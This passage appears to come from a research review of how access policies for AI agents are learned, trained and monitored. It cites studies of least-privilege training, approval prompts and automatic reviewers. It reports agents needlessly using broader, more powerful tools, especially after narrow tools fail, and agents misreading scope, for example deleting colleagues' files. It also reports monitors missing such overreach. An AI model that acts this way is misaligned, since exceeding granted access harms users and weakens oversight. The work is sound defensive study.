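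The check for contradictions works because the vocabulary is finite. The check also prevents a policy from stating an exception to one rule in a second, overlapping rule. To let nurses read charts but keep trainees out of psychiatric ones, the policy would need one rule that lets nurses who aren't trainees read any chart and another that lets all nurses read charts that aren't psychiatric.

On a mixture of three safety benchmarks, the rules reached an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the best system that kept its lessons in ordinary language. The score is averaged over allowed and refused actions, so a system that allowed everything would score badly. By the end, the rules covered between 80% and 89% of the actions on the separate benchmarks. Removing the verifier lowered F1 by 0.13, and removing the wait for evidence lowered it by 0.03.

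The setting Nguyen and colleagues chose makes that wait a weak filter. A rule takes effect once its estimated error rate is at least as likely to be below 5% as above it. A rule that is wrong in one case out of ten has a 25% chance of getting through its first 13 cases without a contradiction. Requiring 95% certainty that the error rate is below 5% would take 58 supporting cases. They chose the looser setting so that rules could take effect when feedback is scarce. They acknowledge that the evidence for a rule can include the cases it was derived from, which makes the rule look more accurate than it is.

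VEPA also counts evidence for a rule as a whole. Suppose a rule lets the clinic's agent send schedules to anyone on the staff, and in all 13 supporting cases the schedules went to nurses. The rule becomes active for doctors and temporary workers too. Unlike Rhapsody's reliability measure, VEPA's count does not detect groups that have no evidence of their own.

Nguyen and colleagues also reversed 10% of the feedback at random, and their system still scored highest, at 0.81. But that score counts only actions covered by active rules, and noise should mainly reduce how many actions those rules cover. The reversed feedback would contradict even a perfect rule in about 10% of its cases, so after 100 cases the rule would have roughly a 2% chance of meeting the 5% standard.

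Unlike access logs, the benchmarks also include correctly labeled actions that the system should refuse. These make up about half of the benchmarks' actions.

### Training agents to use less

Another approach trains the agent to request less access, without changing the rules. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) first measured how often agents use more powerful tools than they need. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three broader ones, any of which could do the job. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent might have one tool that reads only the calendar and another that can search the whole workspace. The narrow tools sometimes failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

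Six of the 11 models used a broader tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of the scenarios. The small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, and three models stayed below 10%. Tool failures made this more common. GPT-5.2 started with a broader tool in only five scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two.

Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably stop them from using needlessly powerful tools. One such method cut a model's score for harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of needlessly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues then trained models to prefer narrow tools and to retry after temporary errors. This lowered Qwen3-8B's use of needlessly powerful tools from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability.

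Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, measured authority in more detail, in an environment where the agent's commands have real effects. They score each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, contacting outside systems, reading secrets, affecting many things at once and making lasting changes. Each task has a sufficient level for each kind, which the researchers set in advance. For every kind of authority:

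excess = the larger of 0 and (highest level used − sufficient level)

If the task is to read a bug report and suggest a fix, the level of authority the agent needs for changing data is 0. An agent that edits the code has used more authority than the task requires, even if the edit is correct.

Tu and Tu rewarded a small model for finishing tasks and penalized it for excess authority. On 500 new tasks, it finished safely in 98.5% of attempts, up from 64.4%, and attempts with excess authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%. Tu and Tu chose this run as the best of three based on a subset of the same tasks, on which the other two runs reached about 86%.

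The trained model's restraint didn't automatically carry over to unfamiliar settings. In Yang and colleagues' scenarios, it overused powerful tools in 45.0% of cases, compared with 45.2% before training. After further training that included 200 tasks in the style of those scenarios, the rate fell to 38.1%, and to 26.7% when the prompt also reminded the model to use as little privilege as possible. Tu and Tu recommend keeping permission checks and isolated environments because training can't guarantee what an agent will do.

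### Rules that users write themselves

Users could also state their own policy instead of having it guessed from their behavior. Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, another had a model review the actions, and a third wrote rules beforehand.

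The people in the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% in the group asked to approve each action and 54% with automatic review.

The reason appears to be that the rules decided very little. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which sent the decision back to the user. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, the user approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but they didn't reliably save time once setup time was included. Yan compared whole designs that differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show which feature made people approve more.

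A working version would also need to sort every tool into the right category. Yan's classifier, which uses only a tool's description, matched the human labels exactly for 69 of 100 new tools. The experiment avoided this source of error by fixing the categories in advance.

### Approval histories as access logs

Approval histories, like access logs, contain far more approvals than denials. Tu and Tu cite a finding by Anthropic that users accepted about 93% of the permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code. That is close to the 94% of requests allowed in Amazon's Kaggle log.

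Approvals are better evidence than log entries in one respect, because an approval is a person's answer to a question, while a log entry shows what the implemented policy allowed, possibly without anyone having thought about it. An approval's value depends on whether the person considered the question. A 93% approval rate doesn't show whether people do this, because most prompts may concern harmless actions. The more relevant measure is how often people approve actions they should refuse.

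In Yan's study, people who decided on every action separately let through about 40% of the unrequested ones, and those with standing rules let through about 60%. Some of these approvals may have been sincere, since people can welcome actions they didn't ask for. The study also used a simulated day, so careless answers had no real consequences.

If approvals like these became training data, a noise filter would not remove them, just as it did not remove the ward nurses' habit of opening discharged patients' records. The noise tests for VEPA reversed 10% of the feedback, but if the feedback came from Yan's participants, at least 40% of the unrequested actions would be labeled "allow".

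Replacing the person with a model removes the fatigue but adds other errors. Tu and Tu report that Anthropic's automatic reviewer missed 17% of 52 test actions in which the agent had gone too far. In an outside test, the reviewer missed as many as 81% and did not check 36.8% of the actions.

Over-assignment and excess authority are also related, but the first compares a policy with the record, and the second compares an agent's actions with its task. If a user approved an unnecessary action, the permission appears in the record, so it doesn't count as an over-assignment. An agent may also hold many unneeded permissions that it never uses, which a test of its behavior alone will miss. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) therefore recommends also testing which unauthorized effects the system would still allow.

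### Actions that nobody can list

Permissions granted without support in the log are harder to count for an AI agent than in policy mining. A miner can list every combination of user and permission and count the unsupported ones that its policy grants. Universal cross-validation depends on such a list. An agent with an email tool can send any text to any address, so its list would be endless.

Listing the tools an agent may use isn't enough to stop it from violating a policy. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) built test cases in which agents either follow or violate a policy. In every violation, the agent used an allowed tool in a way that broke the policy, such as by opening a file it shouldn't have.

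VEPA's fixed vocabulary makes the possibilities countable again, but it treats very different actions as the same. "Confidential data to an outside recipient" could mean one invoice sent to the clinic's auditor or the whole patient database sent to a stranger, and a tally of allowed combinations would count both as one item. Researchers can still measure errors on a set of test cases, but the result depends on which cases they thought to include.

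### Permissions that change with the task

Roles work partly because jobs change slowly, but an agent's job can change with every message. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything in GitLab, so an approval from the first task is weak evidence of what the second requires.

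The right permissions also depend on how the agent chooses to do the task. Zhou and Zhang describe a report that an agent can prepare either on the user's own system or by sending more data to an outside service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, even though the task doesn't require them all. A miner that sees only traces of the second plan would find good support for all of them. Some limits apply to totals. If an agent is allowed to buy one item and asks two other agents to help, each could buy one without exceeding its own limit, and the user would end up with two.

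An agent's log has one advantage over a hospital's, because it can include the user's request, which lets a learner compare each action with the task that led to it. But the learner has to distinguish the user's words from text the agent found while working. Zhou and Zhang point out that a document can't authorize the agent to send a report to someone new, even if the document supplied a fact for that report.

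### What the model already knows

A conventional miner can't learn anything from an empty log. Wu and colleagues' model could predict some of people's preferences before it was given any of their decisions. At that stage, it was slightly less accurate than a rule that shares everything, but it refused 69% of what people refused. A model can also predict answers about types of data missing from its examples, such as passport numbers, because it already has information about what they are.

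This knowledge reflects what people in general tend to want. Participants disagreed most about data such as account credentials, employment details and driver's license numbers, and predictions for such divisive data were often poor. An organization's unusual rules pose a similar problem. Without information that the clinic's head nurse needs invoices, a language model would sensibly guess that she doesn't. This error is also harder to spot than one in a mined rule, because nothing in the log caused it.

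### The agent's part in its own record

Employees also influence the logs that miners learn from, and a deployed policy then shapes the next log. An agent has more influence because it chooses the plan, the tools and often the wording of the approval request. Wu and colleagues' participants usually shared unnecessary data when they believed the task needed it, and an agent that asks for too much can create that belief.

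If a company ran a trial period like AgentGuardian's using Qwen3-8B before its extra training, and the model behaved as it did in Yang and colleagues' scenarios, its traces would often include needlessly powerful tools. A policy learned from those traces would allow the tools, and narrowing the policy to match the log would not remove them. Thousands of users may also rely on the same model, so the same unnecessary tool choices would appear in all their records. Noise filters for access logs would have trouble removing these errors, because the filters work best when errors are scattered and unrelated.

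An agent can also misjudge what it may do. If a user tells it to tidy a shared folder, it might take that as permission to delete a colleague's files. A record of what agents believed they were allowed to do would therefore be a poor substitute for the user's own decisions.

Agents are easier to test than employees, though. An operator can rerun the task on copies of the accounts, with the broader tools removed. If the agent still finishes, the task didn't require those tools, even if they appear often in its traces.
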